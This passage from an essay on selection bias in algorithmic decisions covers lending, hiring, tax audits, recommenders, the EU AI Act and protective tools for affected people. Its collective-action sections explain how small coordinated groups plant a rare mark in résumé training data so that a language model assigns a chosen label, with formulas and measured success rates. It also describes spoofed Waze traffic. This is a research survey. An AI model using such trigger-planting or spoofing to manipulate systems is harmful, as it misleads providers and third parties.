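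Marlin and colleagues trained a model on about 218,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate, then had it predict 50,000 ratings of randomly selected songs. When the model did not account for how people choose what to rate, its average error was 1.21 stars. The error fell to 0.71 when the researchers supplied the probabilities of those choices, estimated from 400 other listeners who had contributed only 4,000 random ratings in total.

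Another model learned the probabilities, with the earlier estimates as a guide. It beat the model that ignored selection, but its error was still far above 0.71 because it inferred that almost every missing rating was a two. So the chosen ratings contained too little information to show how people had chosen what to rate.

The chosen ratings could also mislead an engineer about which model was better. Without the probabilities, more complex models matched the chosen ratings more closely but predicted the random ones slightly worse. All the listeners had volunteered for the experiment, and the 5,400 already rated songs, so the results may not apply to people who never do.

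### Neighbourhoods that report late

Boston's Street Bump app used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes. It could find only potholes that its users drove over, so streets where few people owned smartphones or ran the app could look smoother than they were. A city that relies on residents' complaints has a similar problem, because a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few fallen trees or residents who are slow to report them.

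Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved part of this problem with a record that many cities already keep, the number of times people report the same incident. The first report proves that the incident exists. Any further reports, up to the time an inspector arrives, show how often residents report something that is definitely there. If $M_i$ people report incident $i$ again during the $T_i$ days in which the analyst counts reports, the estimated reporting rate is

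$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

and the average delay before a first report is $1/\lambda$.

Suppose residents report 100 fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods, and an analyst counts repeat reports for 10 days after each tree's first report. In one neighbourhood, residents make 200 repeat reports over those 1,000 tree-days, or 0.2 per tree per day, so the first report comes an average of 5 days after a tree falls. In the other, they make 50, so the average delay is 20 days. The analyst does not need to know when a tree fell or how many trees went unreported.

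The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. The choice of counting period also matters, because an analyst who stopped just before the second report would always find no repeats. Liu and colleagues stop counting at the inspection or repair, or after 100 days. They also allow for incidents that could attract only one report, perhaps because an official has marked the spot, and estimate these at 66% of the total.

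The method was applied to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. For an average-sized tree, the estimated delays were about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan.

| Problem | Average delay in Manhattan | Average delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
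| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in those with more college graduates. Counting complaints would not have revealed this, because areas with more reported incidents per tree tended to report problems slightly more slowly.

Liu and colleagues checked their predicted reporting delays against data from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. Many trees fell at about the same time, so the researchers knew roughly how long each took to be reported. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average actual delays followed the predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The city could therefore use the estimates to decide which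 neighbourhoods to inspect without waiting for complaints, but not to tell how long a particular tree had been down.

The method works for problems that several people are likely to come across separately, such as potholes. It doesn't easily handle bedbugs in a flat, because the people who know about them talk to each other. For the same reason, it could help with emergency calls about incidents in the street, but would help less with the unreported burglaries that distorted the Bogotá simulation.

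### What made a gap recoverable

The corrections that worked used information that the original selection had not filtered out. Death records included patients whom doctors had never tested, and health records contained signs of illness as well as bills. Listeners rated songs they hadn't chosen, and residents reported trees that the city already knew about. A lender has no equivalent record for the people it refuses unless it lends to some of them or finds out how they repay someone else. Its files on accepted applicants did not make up for the missing records, even with elaborate statistics.

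A small amount of such information was often enough to correct an average, but it was much less useful for judging individuals. Knowing the overall share of good payers recovered two-thirds of the strict lender's lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required knowing which applicants would repay, and the reject inference methods recovered none of it. Doctors' ECGs and judges' impressions had opposite effects on the quality of their decisions, so an analyst can't tell in advance whether decisions based on unrecorded information will leave the missing cases better or worse than they look on file.

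## Who pays for looking where it does not pay

A lender that makes test loans to people it would normally refuse bears the loss when those loans fail. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants thinks there is a one-in-four chance that people with short credit histories are good customers, and a three-in-four chance that they are as risky as the other people it refuses. It could find out by lending to 50 of them for a year.

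If the group is good, the lender should expect 3 defaults. At the earlier figures of \$200 earned on each repaid loan and \$2,000 lost on each default, it would make \$3,400. If the group is bad, it should expect about 12 defaults and a loss of \$16,400. Given a one-in-four chance that the group is good, the test costs \$11,450 on average. A good group would bring in an extra \$6,800 a year from then on, so the average gain is \$1,700 a year. The lender would need almost seven years to recover its money, so a manager with a shorter horizon will turn the test down.

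The calculation changes if it includes the borrowers. Suppose a loan is worth \$300 to each person who repays it, perhaps because it replaces a more expensive loan. If the group is good, 94 borrowers gain \$28,200 a year and the lender gains \$6,800, for a total of \$35,000. A quarter of that is \$8,750 a year, which would cover the cost of the test in about 16 months. This leaves out the harm that default does to borrowers.

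Competition widens the difference. If the test succeeds, other lenders can see the repayments at the credit bureau and offer loans to the same people without having lost money on the loans that failed. Interest rates would then fall, which would help borrowers but remove the profit meant to pay for the test. A lender loses profit by overlooking good customers, but here that profit is too small and comes too slowly to justify looking for them.

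Small groups are at a particular disadvantage because a test on 50 people costs the same however many similar applicants there are, but its value grows with their number. With 1,000 such applicants a year instead of 100, the lender would recover its costs in about eight months.

### Interviews for unusual candidates

Employers face the same choice when they decide whom to interview. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired only about 10% of the people it interviewed.

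The researchers trained two models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had each choose interviewees from the applicants of the next 16 months. The standard model ranks people by their predicted chance of getting and accepting a job if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[y \mid X] + 1.96\,\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}\,(X-\bar{X})}$$

$X$ is the applicant's recorded traits and $\bar{X}$ is their average. $V$ measures how much the traits vary among the people whose interview results the model has already learned from. The bonus is therefore largest for people unlike those the company has interviewed before.

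If the file contained a single yes-or-no trait and that trait was rare, the bonus would be about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier interviewees who had it. That is 0.20 after 100 such people and 0.10 after 400. An applicant with a predicted chance of 15% would score 0.35 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The bonus shrinks as results come in, and after that the model keeps choosing people with the trait only if enough of them succeed.

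| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because recruiters had not interviewed everyone the models chose. Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting, which would give misleading estimates if recruiters had picked people for good reasons that aren't in the data. They argue that this is unlikely, since recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the recorded facts. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters chose did no better in interviews than those lenient recruiters chose.

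Both models did far better than the recruiters, but that comparison reveals little about exploration. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. It should eventually have made up for this by learning more, but Li and colleagues saw no clear sign that either model learned during the 16 months. The standard model's hiring rate seemed to decline until the two were level, though the estimates are too noisy to be sure.

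The benefit of learning appeared only in simulations. The researchers gradually raised one group's prospects until the company would hire everyone in it. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard model, which rarely selected them for interviews. In another simulation, a group's prospects fell, and the exploring model selected fewer people from that group for interviews once it had detected the decline.

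A quota produced diversity, but with a much lower hiring rate. When Li and colleagues made the standard model match the racial mix of the applicants in every batch of 100, only about 10% of its choices would have led to a hire. The quota required roughly one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, whether the batch contained several strong candidates or none.

All of this evidence comes from past records, which also slowed the exploring model's learning. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it could learn from only those 5. A live trial would give better evidence, but Li and colleagues found no report of any company using such a method to hire. They also note that a company that explores might find strong candidates whom its competitors overlook, but would gain less if those competitors explored too.

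### New videos

Exploration does less harm on a recommendation platform, because a bad suggestion wastes only a little of someone's time, though the usual measurements can still make exploration look like a mistake. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a month-long experiment that reserved a slot for new content on a platform with billions of users. Total time on the platform fell slightly, so a manager who looked only at that measure would have ended the experiment. But time spent on material from small creators rose by 5.5%.

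Su, Wang and colleagues at Google explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) why ordinary tests miss the benefit of exploration. They ran their experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms. In an ordinary test, engineers show some users recommendations from a new system and compare those users with everyone else. Both groups watch videos from the same library, so when the exploring group discovers a good video, the other group soon gets it too.

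They solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the library, while a second group of the same size gets a different 5% without exploration. The exploring system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and had to compete with the rest.

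Exploration led to a 119% increase in the number of videos that then received more than 100 positive reactions within a week. The number that passed 10 million within three months rose by 54%, with similar increases at 10,000 and one million. The system was therefore finding future hits as well as minor successes.

Su and colleagues hid a random part of a platform's video library from some users for four weeks to test whether viewers benefit from a larger library. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that could find an audience. The researchers infer that adding such videos would satisfy more users, though they accept that the benefit may level off in a large library.

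They also tested a system that draws each video's score at random from a range, which is wider when the prediction of the viewer's reaction is less certain. Over six weeks, positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose, so here the benefits of exploration made up for its losses almost immediately.

These experiments are good evidence that a provider can profit from exploring when it receives the gains. The platform keeps the viewers who like the new videos and the creators who upload more of them. In these experiments, success meant more satisfied users. That measure would give Waze no reason to find out how its routes affect the residents of Leonia.

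### Random tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, explores at public expense. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its National Research Program, which selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random within groups based on income and claimed credits. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one recent estimate put at \$441 billion. It also uses them to train a model that helps select returns for ordinary audits.

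The random audits later helped researchers explain a racial disparity. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

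Ordinary audits showed that gap but could not explain it, because the IRS learns what people failed to report only when it audits them. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 random audits and focused on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting, so larger errors on their returns could not explain the gap.

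Elzayn and colleagues then simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS audited. Two of their models predicted errors from information available before an audit.

| How to choose returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | \$5,952 |
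| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | \$10,164 |

The disparity reversed when the objective changed. Black claimants more often overclaimed the credit by claiming children who didn't qualify. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. According to Elzayn and colleagues, official documents describe the main IRS programme for auditing these claimants as a search for overclaimed credits, and the first model's results closely resemble the agency's own choices.

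Cost gives the IRS a reason to keep targeting overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about \$370, compared with \$23 for other claimants, and changing the objective would raise the share of expensive audits from 3% to 93%. On these figures, a model targeting overclaimed credits would find about \$150 in overclaims for each dollar spent on audits, while a model targeting all unpaid tax would find about \$29 in unpaid tax. (This assumes that the cheap audits would catch every overclaim that the line-by-line audits caught.) An agency with a fixed budget could therefore prefer to target overclaimed credits, even though each audit finds more when the target is all unpaid tax.

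Random audits also miss whatever examiners can't detect. The IRS applies a statistical adjustment for this, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals underreport, from \$145 billion to \$278 billion, and the IRS has not studied what causes the difference.

### Earning revenue and learning at once

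Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. They tested this in a simulation built from past random audits covering 2006 to 2014. For each year, a method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the audit results a year later.

Their own method first predicts how much each audit would recover and groups the returns by that prediction. The agency can choose to have a few of the most promising returns selected outright. For the rest, the method repeatedly draws a group at random, favouring groups with high predictions, and picks a random return from it. Every return has some chance of selection, so inverse propensity weighting can produce an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.

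| Method | Revenue over the period | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | \$12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Always the highest prediction | \$43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | \$41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The researchers' method | \$41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

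Exploration did not increase revenue in this experiment. The method that always chose the highest predictions recovered the most, although its lead over the last two methods may be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues suggest that taxpayers and their returns varied enough for the model to learn without deliberate exploration. The method's weakness was its estimate of the tax gap. A 16.4% error in a gap of \$441 billion would be about \$72 billion.

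The researchers' method nearly eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied widely. Adding the squares of the bias and the spread, then taking the square root, gives a typical error. By that measure, the method with 10% random audits did best, at about 10%, compared with 15% for all-random audits, 19% for always choosing the highest prediction and 31% for the researchers' method. A more cautious version of their method reduced the error to about 25% and recovered \$40.5 million. Henderson and colleagues still prefer it to the third method, because they think public policy needs a guarantee against bias. That preference is reasonable if officials can average the estimates over several years, but less so if they need a single year's figure.

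The IRS has been piloting AI to choose returns for its research audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* found that the agency's controls over these models did not fully follow key accountability practices. In early 2025, the agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and that audit revenue fell from roughly \$10 billion to \$6.5 billion. Even before these cuts, Henderson and colleagues noted pressure to reduce the number of random audits, which recover far less than targeted ones.

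### People who did not volunteer

When the lender tests people with short credit histories, it risks its own money and the credit records of the borrowers, who agreed to a loan but not to take part in an experiment. If the group turns out to be a bad credit risk, about 12 of the 50 will default on loans they would not have received without the test.

One common harm of optimisation systems, according to Overdorf and colleagues, is that the provider benefits from experimenting while users and their surroundings bear the risk. They credit the point to *Exploring or exploiting?*, a 2016 paper by Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach on systems that experiment autonomously.

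How much this matters depends on what the experiment does to people. An unusual job candidate spends an afternoon at an interview she would otherwise have missed. A taxpayer gets audited, and Elzayn and colleagues point out that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. In Henderson and colleagues' data, 53% of random audits changed the tax owed by less than \$200. At that rate, the 15,000 research audits would put about 8,000 people a year through a detailed examination that changed their tax by less than that amount. A court that released defendants at random to learn who would come back would also put potential victims at risk.

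A bonus for uncertainty can help people in one setting and burden them in another. In hiring, it led to more interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants. When Henderson and colleagues added a similar bonus to audit selection, more audits went to people with high incomes, whose returns are harder to predict, and revenue did not rise.

Asking for volunteers would deal with consent, but people who volunteer may differ from those who decline, which brings back selection bias. A lender could instead offer easier terms to borrowers in the test who fall behind. The lender would then bear more of the experiment's cost, which is fair but gives it even less reason to run the test.

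### The privacy cost

Exploration doesn't reveal variables the system ignores, so those have to be collected separately. To learn that applicants with short credit histories pay their rent on time, the lender might ask for their bank statements, which would also show where they shop and whom they pay. Applicants with long histories would not have to reveal any of this. In the 2020 version of *POTs*, Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues warn that fairness measures that need data from more people, or new facts about them, will make privacy problems worse.

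Leaving facts out also has drawbacks. Because the IRS doesn't record race, Elzayn and colleagues could give only a range for the racial disparity in audits, though even the low end was large. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from their exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than among the recruiters' picks, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, and without that common trait on file, the model rated their education and work histories as more unusual and gave them larger bonuses.

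An employer might still choose the version without race. American regulators look for employers that treat applicants differently because of race, and a bonus that depends partly on race could expose a company to that charge.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses missing data and feedback loops in systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, but not navigation apps or video recommenders.

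Article 10 requires training data that represent the relevant people well enough for the system's purpose. Developers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them. They must also check for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the system learns from next.

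Neither article requires a lender to make test loans. The lender could record that it has no repayment data for people with short histories and try to correct for this statistically, although such corrections achieved little in the lending studies. It might also argue that a model its engineers retrain once a year and release as a new version doesn't "continue to learn" within the meaning of Article 15.

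These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

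European law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also widen the legal basis for using some personal data to detect bias. A provider can then more easily find out whom its system is failing, but the people concerned have to trust the provider with more information.

An American rule on government payments comes closer to requiring exploration. Henderson and colleagues describe federal guidelines from 2018 that told agencies to produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. An agency that examines only suspicious cases would struggle to meet that standard, so in practice it has to check some cases at random. In 2021 the government gave agencies more discretion over how to make these estimates. The guidelines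 cover public money, so they would not make a private lender find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

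## Whether those left out can put themselves into the data

Few providers have to look for the people their systems miss, and many would lose money by doing so. The people affected can instead try to change what the system records. A protective optimisation technology (POT) is a tool for doing this without the provider's help. In 2020 Overdorf and colleagues designed two, one for a town with too much through traffic and one for borrowers whom a bank wrongly refuses, and tested both in simulations.

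### Slower streets in Leonia

The first tool chooses streets for Leonia to slow down, so that Waze's users no longer save time by driving through. Slowing one street is rarely enough. Suppose two routes cross a town, taking 4 and 4.5 minutes, while the highway takes 5. If the town adds 2 minutes to the first route, drivers will use the second. The tool therefore looks for the cheapest set of streets that makes every route at least as slow as the highway:

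$$\min_{\mu} \sum_s c_s\,\mu_s \quad \text{such that } t(r) \ge t^* \text{ for every route } r$$

Here $\mu_s$ is 1 if the town slows street $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_s$ is the cost of changing that street, which Overdorf and colleagues set to the street's length. Route $r$ takes time $t(r)$ after the changes, and the highway takes time $t^*$.

With no changes, Waze starts sending drivers through Leonia when the average speed on the highway falls to 31 mph. If the town can add up to 25% to the driving time on each chosen street, the diversions don't start until the highway slows to 26 mph, or 19 mph if it can add 75%. On a street where cars travel at 25 mph, adding 75% to the driving time has the same effect as slowing them to about 14 mph.

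Residents use these streets too, so their own trips take longer. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, adding up to 75% would keep drivers out until highway traffic slowed below 10 mph instead of 16 mph, but it would delay local trips more than in Leonia. Overdorf and colleagues also expect Waze to send the displaced drivers elsewhere, which would move some of the harm to other towns. If highway traffic stopped completely, drivers would come through Leonia whatever the town had done.

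These results come from street maps and estimated travel times. The researchers didn't know Waze's algorithm, so they assumed that it diverts drivers whenever the route through town is faster. That assumption is reasonable for a navigation app, which makes this the more convincing of the two cases. But only a town can use this strategy, because a resident acting alone doesn't control the streets.

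### Ten repaid loans

The second tool relies on the bank retraining its model on repayment records. A group of people take out loans and repay them, which gives the bank evidence that similar applicants are likely to repay. Overdorf and colleagues simulated this with records of 1,000 German loans, 70% of which were repaid. They trained a simple credit model on 800 records, and it classified 75.5% of the other 200 correctly. The researchers wanted to help people with little money in their bank accounts whom the model would wrongly refuse.

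Adding ten carefully chosen repaid loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in this group by 9, or by 7 when other people also took out loans before the bank retrained its model. Wrongful refusals outside the group did not change on average.

However, the bank also approved more people who would default. These mistakes increased sharply with the seventh added loan, when the model began to weigh loan purpose differently. The harm therefore shifted to the bank and, presumably, in part to the borrowers who defaulted. Even the people the tool helps could suffer in the long run if their loans are predatory.

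The simulation made generous assumptions. The organisers had the bank's training data and could retrain a copy of its model to test each possible loan. They also knew which refused applicants would have repaid because, unlike a real lender's records, every record in the dataset included an outcome.

The bank also has to approve the added borrowers, even though they have to resemble the people it refuses. The lender with 1,000 applicants refuses everyone with a short credit history, so nobody with a short history could get a loan to repay. The tool might help people close to the cut-off, but it offers little to a group the lender excludes completely.

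### How few people it takes

Both tools are examples of algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate changes to the data they supply so that a provider's model learns something they want it to learn. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many participants this takes.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the freelancers on a job platform belong to a group. The platform trains its model on a mixture of the group's altered data, $P^*$, and ordinary data, $P_0$:

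$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

The members all add the same inconspicuous mark to their résumés and list the same skill. They want the model to assign that skill to any résumé with the mark. Their success, $S(\alpha)$, is the share of people who would receive the skill label if they added the mark. If the platform's model is the best possible one for the mixed data, then

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

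Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary résumés that already seem to have the mark, and $\Delta$ is the largest lead that any other label has over the chosen one among those résumés. If 1 résumé in 1,000 already has the mark and $\Delta$ is 0.8, a group of about 0.8% of freelancers is enough for 90% success. If only 1 in 10,000 has it, 0.08% is enough. A rare mark works well because the group's own résumés provide nearly all the evidence about what it means.

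Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform, using a language model that predicted up to ten computing skills for each person. When participants could change both the text and the listed skills, they consistently controlled the predictions by altering less than 0.5% of the 25,000 training résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already listed the chosen skill, or 1% to 5% of the dataset. The model then included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Better-trained models were easier to control.

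This is strong evidence that small groups can influence a model, but not that they can supply the information it lacks. An employer can't tell from the mark whether a freelancer has the skill. The method also requires participants to supply training data, and many of the people left out supply none. Residents of Leonia who don't use Waze, for example, have no data to coordinate.

### Correcting a model from inside a minority

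Groups can also try to make a model ignore something. Suppose a recruitment firm's model recognises skills gained at university but misses the same skills when people learned them informally, as members of a disadvantaged minority more often do. Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for the People, by the People*, suggest that members of the minority could use the firm's terms for skills to describe their practical experience. This comes closer to putting a missing fact into the data, since they do have the experience.

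In general, each member would adopt the label that a similar person in the majority would probably have. Nobody can observe that label, so Ben-Dov and colleagues estimated it in three ways, one of which used the labels of the most similar people in the majority. They measured unfairness by comparing the two groups' rates of correct and mistaken positive predictions. In one illustration, changing 66 labels reduced unfairness by more than 75% with almost no loss of accuracy. All three methods usually needed fewer changes than choosing labels at random.

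This takes more people than planting a rare mark. Hardt and colleagues show that a group's success in making the best possible model ignore a signal is at least

$$1 - \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the signal changes the probabilities of the labels on average. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the formula guarantees 77% success to a group that makes up 30% of the data, but only 10% success to one that makes up 10%. In Ben-Dov and colleagues' experiments, the gains in fairness also levelled off at a share of about 30%.

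How people left out can put themselves into the data depends on who records the label. Freelancers can describe their own skills, but a lender decides what to record as a default, so borrowers can change that label only by repaying.

### Why people might not join

Someone who benefits from a campaign without taking part is free riding. Hardt and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. A member receives the benefit $S(\alpha)$ and pays a cost $c$ for taking part, while a non-member receives only a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile when

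$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the cost is 0.2 and free riders get half the benefit, people should join once success exceeds 0.4. In the earlier example with a mark on 1 résumé in 1,000, a group of about 0.13% of freelancers would reach that level. An organiser could pay the first few members, after which others would have their own reasons to join. But if free riders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, and it cannot be higher than 1.

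The reply to this objection works for some campaigns but not others. A mark helps only the people who use it, so free riders gain little. A quiet street in Leonia helps every resident, including those who didn't contribute, so few would pay for speed bumps voluntarily. The town can solve this by using taxes. The group repaying loans to help other applicants has no such solution, because its members bear the cost while strangers benefit.

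### Rival groups

Most of the early research assumed that only one group was acting on a system. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different marks and wanted different labels. In one case, each group succeeded almost completely when it acted alone, but success fell to nearly 25% when both acted. The groups interfered with each other unintentionally, because the software that prepares text for the model treated their two marks as the same symbol, and the model received contradictory evidence about it. With another pair of marks, the second group did no harm and sometimes helped.

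The researchers also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups demoting different films. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to any number of groups. With plenty of data and the best possible model, group $c$ succeeds with its mark if

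$$\alpha_c\,p_c > \sum_{d \neq c} \alpha_d\,\Delta_{cd} + \alpha_0\,\Delta_{c0}$$

On the left, $\alpha_c$ is the group's share of the data and $p_c$ is the share of its records that have the mark. On the right, $\Delta_{cd}$ measures how strongly group $d$'s data link the mark to a different label, and the last term measures this for everyone outside the groups.

Suppose a group with 2% of the data uses a mark that hardly anyone else uses. If a second group uses the same mark for a different label, the first group wins when the second has 1.5% of the data and loses when it has 2.5%. If both groups want the same label, the second group's data helps the first.

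*Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that a smaller, well-coordinated group can do better than a larger one whose members carry out the plan less reliably. In the formula, a group that has 3% of the data but gets the mark right only half the time contributes 1.5%, less than a well-organised group with 2%.

These results strengthen the objection that arms races favour the strong. Overdorf and colleagues themselves warn that the people with the most knowledge and resources would probably use the most effective tools, leaving less powerful people with no influence. If the towns near Leonia slowed their streets, the diverted traffic might end up in a town that couldn't afford the work. In New York, residents of richer areas already report fallen trees faster without any special tool.

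They reply that designers should build tools for people with less power. This is a reasonable goal, but nothing in the formula gives a weaker group an advantage, and once a method is public anyone can use it. The objection therefore seems right wherever groups compete for the same thing. It matters less when a group's aim conflicts with nobody else's, as when freelancers with real but informal experience want the model to recognise that experience.

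### How providers respond

A provider can try to limit what groups achieve. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) tested a common privacy technique that limits each record's influence on training and adds random noise. On résumés, images and bank marketing data, stronger privacy settings meant that a group needed more members to succeed, but they also made the provider's model less accurate. The researchers found no specific evidence that companies use privacy rules to block collective action, though they warn that privacy could serve as a pretext.

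The same technique can protect members by making them harder to identify from the model. The researchers' cost calculations suggest that a group might sometimes prefer stronger privacy, even though it would then need more members.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies groups that try to correct a trained model's mistakes by changing only what they submit to it, not its training data. Defences against this also worked but reduced accuracy. The paper argues that providers have little reason to use these defences, since providers presumably prefer correct predictions. That is plausible for a photo classifier, but less so when the provider profits from the outcome the group is trying to change.

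Some campaigns do a provider little harm. Baumann studied fans who coordinated to promote an artist on a music service, and found that the campaign only marginally affected the quality of recommendations. In an optimistic scenario where the artist was about to become popular anyway, it improved them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) examines social media movements that encourage people to interact with certain posts to change what the platform recommends. Data Skeptic's podcast interview with Fedorova, *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems* (2026), describes the surprising finding that such movements can help a platform by giving it clearer evidence of what users want.

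It also describes how hard it is to tell coordinated users from bots. A platform that removes suspected bots could therefore punish protesters, even unintentionally. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) observes that people want to know their chances of success before they change their data, because changing it may put them at risk. The risk is greater for workers than for music fans, since a driver who loses her account loses her income. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta et al., 2026) argues that the technical design and rules of work platforms both enable and restrict workers' resistance.

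Overdorf and colleagues reply that retaliation exposes how much a provider depends on its power over people. That exposure might help a campaign with public support, but it doesn't replace the driver's lost income. The cases above suggest that retaliation is most likely when a group moves costs onto the provider, as in lending, and least likely when the group's changes also make the system more accurate.

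### Honesty

Residents near busy roads have reported nonexistent traffic to Waze to keep drivers off their streets. Gürses told Phenomenal World that some people had called the work on POTs unethical because it interferes with systems. She replied that the systems were already interfering with people, and asked why nobody had questioned the ethics of a system that depends on tax-funded infrastructure.

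Her reply is a good answer to the provider, but a false report may harm someone else. A driver who relies on the app and takes a longer route to hospital because of an invented traffic jam has done nothing to the residents. Phenomenal World also describes an experiment in which researchers made phones appear to be moving slowly along a highway. Waze sent its users elsewhere, and the highway became emptier. The diverted traffic could have gone through other towns.

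Many interventions, such as installing a real speed bump, don't involve a false statement. The borrowers in the German simulation really would repay their loans, though the organisers choose them to change how the bank assesses other people. Some customers of the delivery service Instacart tipped 22 cents in the app and gave the rest in cash, so that a larger recorded tip would not reduce the worker's pay. This hid the full tip from the company but didn't mislead other customers.

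Karan and colleagues object to calling everyone who changes a system's inputs an attacker, because the word implies that the system deserves protection. They are right that a group's purpose matters, but its effect on others matters too. A freelancer who uses a hidden mark to claim a skill she lacks could take a job from someone who has it, whereas one who describes her real experience in words the model recognises gives the employer better information.

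### Records that communities keep

People can also build their own records instead of changing a provider's. Activists across Latin America count killings of women, often from news reports, because official statistics can miss cases or leave out why the killing happened and who the killer was. The activists can record these and other missing details without a provider's permission.

A second list also helps to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose activists record 80 killings in a city and the police record 60, with 40 on both lists. The activists have found two-thirds of the cases known to the police. If they also found two-thirds of all the others, there were

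$$\frac{80 \times 60}{40} = 120$$

killings in total. The two lists together contain 100, so about 20 are missing from both.

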